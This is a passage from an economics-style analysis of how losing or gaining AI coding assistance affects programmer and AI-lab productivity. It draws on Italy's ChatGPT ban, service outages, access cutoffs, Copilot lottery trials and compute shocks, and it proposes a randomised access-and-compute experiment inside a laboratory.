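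Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and allowed it again on April 28. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the authority was enforcing privacy law, not responding to economic conditions. The timing was therefore close to random with respect to programmers.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) gave the first estimate of the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban. It compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release fell by about half in the first two business days, then recovered. Their total activity did not change significantly. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that people had been busy getting around the ban. If so, the ban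 also reduced output by taking up their time, and the drop does not measure what ChatGPT had contributed.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that version with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which found no significant overall effect of the ban. The new study covered more than 36,000 users, including users in Spain, and used broader measures of output over four working days on each side of the ban. The margin of error runs from a 4 per cent fall to a 9 per cent rise in the chance that a user was active on a given day. Users closed about a third fewer issues (reported bugs and requests), while less experienced users became more active and had more of their code accepted.

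Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over sixteen weeks, including all four weeks without ChatGPT. In their sample of 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal, losing access lowered productivity by 6.4 per cent. They argue that a four-day window is too short because software development runs in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. They also found that novices gained most from ChatGPT, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that novices did better without it. The longer window does not obviously explain this difference. Because the results are so sensitive to the sample and the outcome measured, the ban supports at most a modest average effect.

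An average over all developers also understates the effect on those who stopped using AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no data on who used ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, remained available during the ban, and searches for tools that bypass internet blocks jumped. A 6.4 per cent fall in average output implies an 8 per cent fall among those who stopped using AI if the ban made 80 per cent of developers stop, and a 43 per cent fall if it made 15 per cent stop.

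Comparing more countries does not fix this. *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) found more code uploads and more projects per person where ChatGPT was available than where governments had banned it. Governments that ban ChatGPT tend to restrict much else online, so other differences between the countries could have contributed to the gap.

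Outages are more frequent than bans, and analysts can time them to the minute. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) counts the seconds of ChatGPT outage between each student's first and last submission for each question, and uses that number as an instrument for copying answers from a language model. Slower students run into more outages, so the analysis also adjusts for time taken. A laboratory could do the same with its researchers' working hours if the outages affect the internal systems its staff use.

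Outages can visibly affect work that can't wait. Singapore Management University reports that trading on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6 per cent below average during eight major ChatGPT outages in 2023. But a researcher who loses her coding agent for three hours can read papers instead and write the code that evening. The evidence for software is mostly anecdotal, such as a startup founder's claim about a February 2026 outage in NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*. Heavy demand can also cause outages, which then occur when people are unusually busy.

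A longer interruption came in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after the models were released. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone from June 12 and restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1. If Anthropic had been able to check, foreign staff who lost the models could have been compared with American colleagues on the same team who kept them. Because everyone lost access, there was no such comparison group. Users had also barely begun to use the models and could go back to Claude Opus 4.8.

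Limits based on ownership last longer. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended its ban on Chinese customers to any firm more than 50 per cent owned by companies based in China or other unsupported regions. Researchers could normally use a cut-off like this to estimate the effect of losing access, because firms with 49 and 51 per cent Chinese ownership should otherwise be similar. But few AI developers are likely to be near the cut-off, and the ban also covers firms below it that such companies control in other ways.

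The limits did not keep determined laboratories out, either. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of training their own models on its answers. Training data is a different benefit from help with research. Even if the limits had worked, any slowdown would have reflected the loss of both.

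The closest case to a frontier laboratory losing its AI tools is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to VentureBeat, its staff used Claude through Cursor until Anthropic cut them off in January 2026. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding* quotes a memo in which the co-founder Tony Wu told staff, "We will get a hit on productivity". The memo is useful evidence of what an insider expected, but nobody measured the loss.

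The effect of AI assistance at xAI would be difficult to measure now. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* says that engineers kept using Claude through personal accounts and an intermediary. Meanwhile, the pretraining team shrank to fewer than five people, four leaders of the coding models left within months, and Musk rented out much of the compute. If xAI's models fell behind, AI assistance, staff and compute would all be possible causes.

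Cursor's users had a milder version of the same shock in September 2026, when OpenAI withdrew its models from the editor's standard menu. IDC (2026) notes that developers could still use supported models by connecting their own OpenAI accounts, so the withdrawal may have changed how developers paid for AI more than how much they used AI.

### Shocks to compute and staff

US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy. Some observers have concluded from these developers' rapid progress that better methods can make up for missing chips. Anthropic replies that the progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation because it competes with these developers and campaigns for the controls, but the copying gives Chinese developers a source of progress besides their own compute and research.

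The size of the shock is also unknown, because Epoch AI's compute estimates leave out Chinese developers. Without knowing how far the controls reduced those developers' compute, an analyst can't calculate how much their progress changed per unit of compute lost.

A late delivery is a better instrument in principle. If a data centre opens three months late because an electrical transformer did not arrive, the delay is unrelated to how the research is going. But the laboratory decides which uses of compute to cut. It may tighten customers' usage limits and leave experiments untouched, in which case research compute hardly changes. An analyst would need the planned and actual delivery dates and monthly records of how the laboratory divided its chips.

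New contracts can increase compute just as suddenly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which would give it more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month. But Anthropic said the new capacity would directly benefit its subscribers, and it raised their usage limits the same day. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) describes Anthropic as struggling to meet demand. Anthropic's chief executive said the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen closer to 80-fold, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Better models presumably drove much of that demand, so progress helped to cause the increase in compute as well as resulting from it.

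Even if the contract had been a perfect instrument, its effect would have been too small to detect in benchmark scores. If each chip counts as one H100, the contract added compute equal to about 18 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total at the end of 2025. If experiments had received a proportional share, overall progress would have sped up by about 5 per cent under Greenblatt's formula. That is less than 1 point a year on Anthropic's old trend, but a change must be about 11 points a year to be reliably detectable with eight models.

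Mass departures and hiring raids change the research staff abruptly, but rarely at random. People tend to leave laboratories that are already in trouble, and rivals try to recruit those whose projects are going well. Raids also distort the comparison group. Suppose ten researchers who add 1 point a year to laboratory A's progress move to laboratory B and contribute as much there. A's annual progress falls by 1 point and B's rises by 1, so the difference between them changes by 2 points, twice what the researchers contribute. Renting compute to another laboratory creates the same problem, as when Anthropic rented Musk's chips.

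### Random access at three companies

A lottery avoids most of these problems because winning doesn't depend on anything about the participants. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three trials in which companies gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot. In the table, "completed tasks" means pull requests.

| Company | Developers | Trial | Who got access | Effect of use on completed tasks (standard error) |
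|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022–April 2023 | A random half | +27% (13) |
| Accenture | 320 | July–December 2023 | A random 61% | +18% (19) |
| Unnamed Fortune 100 manufacturer | 3,054 | September–October 2023 | Everyone, with random start dates | +54% (43) |
| Combined | | | | +26% (10) |

Many developers with access never used the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5 per cent signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails months later raised the figure to 42.5 per cent. Cui and colleagues used the lottery as an instrument for use, because comparing users with non-users would bring back the problem that developers chose whether to use the tool.

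A hypothetical company offers a tool to 100 randomly chosen developers and withholds it from another 100. In each group, 40 developers are keen enough to use the tool if offered it.

| | Keen developers (40) | Other developers (60) | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month, tool offered | 15 | 10 | 12.0 |
| Tasks a month, tool withheld | 12 | 10 | 10.8 |

The offer raised average output by 1.2 tasks and use by 40 percentage points. Dividing 1.2 by 0.4 gives the true effect of 3 tasks per user, an increase of 25 per cent on the 12 tasks those developers would otherwise have completed. Comparing users with non-users in the first group would give 5 tasks, because keen developers would complete more tasks even without AI. The company doesn't need to identify the keen developers in the second group, because the lottery ensures that both groups contain about as many.

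The estimate applies only to people who use the tool because they were offered it. It is also valid only if the offer affects outcomes solely through use of the tool. That is doubtful at Accenture, where developers with access to the tool received training and managers encouraged them to use it.

The combined estimate of 26 per cent is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from about 6 to 46 per cent, and Microsoft's trial accounts for almost two-thirds of its weight. A before-and-after comparison of the same developers gives 6 per cent overall, which is lower than the combined estimate, but 53 per cent at Accenture, which is higher than the lottery estimate of 18 per cent. Studies without random assignment can therefore give results that are too low or too high, although the lottery estimates are too noisy to show by how much.

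These trials are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI's usefulness, because the Copilot of 2022 and 2023 completed lines of code and could not carry out a task alone. Later agents raised coding activity far more, although Demirer and colleagues found that the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent. The trials are still good models for a laboratory, which can also learn from what went wrong. Microsoft's ended early because developers in the control group wanted the tool, and Accenture abandoned another trial after laying off 42 per cent of the participants.

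### Why short shocks miss model capability

A brief loss of AI assistance may reduce the number of tasks a developer completes that week, but it barely affects a model's capability, which depends on months of experiments by many teams.

If METR's central figures are right, Anthropic's scores rise by about 27 points a year, and AI assistance makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Without AI, the scores would rise by about 16 points a year. A laboratory that lost all its AI tools for 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 suspension, would therefore end up 0.6 points behind. After four weeks, the length of Italy's ban, it would be about 0.8 points behind. Both gaps are much smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score, which is about 4 points.

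Task speed during a short shock also doesn't reliably show the effect of a permanent loss. Staff can spend a week on planning and keep using software that agents wrote earlier, which makes AI look less important than it is. On the other hand, people who have not written code by hand for a year may be unusually slow until they get some practice. A laboratory without AI tools for a year would also hire differently and give its researchers fewer chips. An instrument for capability would have to last through at least one full cycle of research and training, and no company would accept such a long disruption for its whole staff.

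### A two-by-two experiment inside a laboratory

A laboratory could instead randomise access among its own teams and measure an outcome that responds within weeks. It could combine random start dates, like those at the Fortune 100 company, with Cunningham and colleagues' proposal to vary teams' labour and compute at random. When a new internal model is ready, a lottery would give half the teams access immediately and the rest four weeks later. A separate lottery would give half the teams 20 per cent more experiment compute than usual and the others 20 per cent less, so that one group has 1.5 times as much as the other. Chips that run coding agents would not count towards these allocations.

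To count as a result, a change would have to improve a standard small model by a set amount. This rule comes closer to measuring algorithmic progress than counting code or experiments does. An invented outcome for the four groups might be:

| Results per team in four weeks | Less compute | More compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 12 |
| New model | 13 | 17 |

With less compute, the new model raises output from 10 to 13 results, a factor of 1.3. With the old model, the extra compute raises output from 10 to 12, a factor of 1.2. If the two effects multiplied, teams with both would produce 10 × 1.3 × 1.2, or 15.6 results. They produce 17, which is 1.09 times as many. The factor of 1.09 is the interaction between the new model and the extra compute, and it can't be attributed to either alone.

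The interaction also tests the formulas used in growth accounting. Under Cobb-Douglas it is 1. A factor above 1 means labour and compute are complements, and one below 1 means they are easier to substitute than Cobb-Douglas assumes. The compute effect also gives an estimate of the exponent on compute. A factor of 1.2 from 1.5 times the compute implies an exponent of 0.45, the value Greenblatt assumed.

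Because compute limits are fixed, this comparison measures only the direct effect of AI assistance. To measure the total effect, the laboratory could add two groups of similar teams, one with the new model and one with the old, and let both request as many chips as they like. The extra compute used by the teams with the new model would be the compute response at the centre of the dispute over METR's 80 per cent.

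Some of these effects would take much longer to detect than others. Suppose the laboratory has ten teams in each of the four groups, and their output in any four weeks varies by 30 per cent for unrelated reasons. Each round compares the four weeks before the lotteries with the four weeks after, and the laboratory draws new groups for every round. If the true effects are those in the table, two rounds would probably be enough to detect the effect of the new model, and three the effect of compute. Detecting an interaction of 1.09 would take about 75 rounds. If the two inputs were perfect complements, so that neither helped alone but both together raised output by half, detecting the interaction would take about four rounds.

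The main drawback is the delay to research. In the example, teams with the old model average 11 results and those with the new one average 15, so withholding the new model from half the teams for four weeks reduces their combined output by 13 per cent, the equivalent of almost four days of research. Anthropic spent roughly $6 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026. If the forty teams used all of that compute, each round would waste about $120 million worth. Varying compute reduces output far less, since one group's gain nearly offsets the other's loss. By Greenblatt's formula, the uneven split lowers total output by about half a per cent.

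Some teams would try to get the new model early, as Microsoft's control group did with Copilot. The laboratory could still treat the lottery as an instrument for actual use of the model, but every team that gets around the delay makes the estimate less precise. METR expects shorter, more intensive trials to improve compliance, which is a reason to keep the delay to four weeks. Copying between teams would again make the measured effect too small, so the laboratory should assign teams that share a lot of code to the same group.
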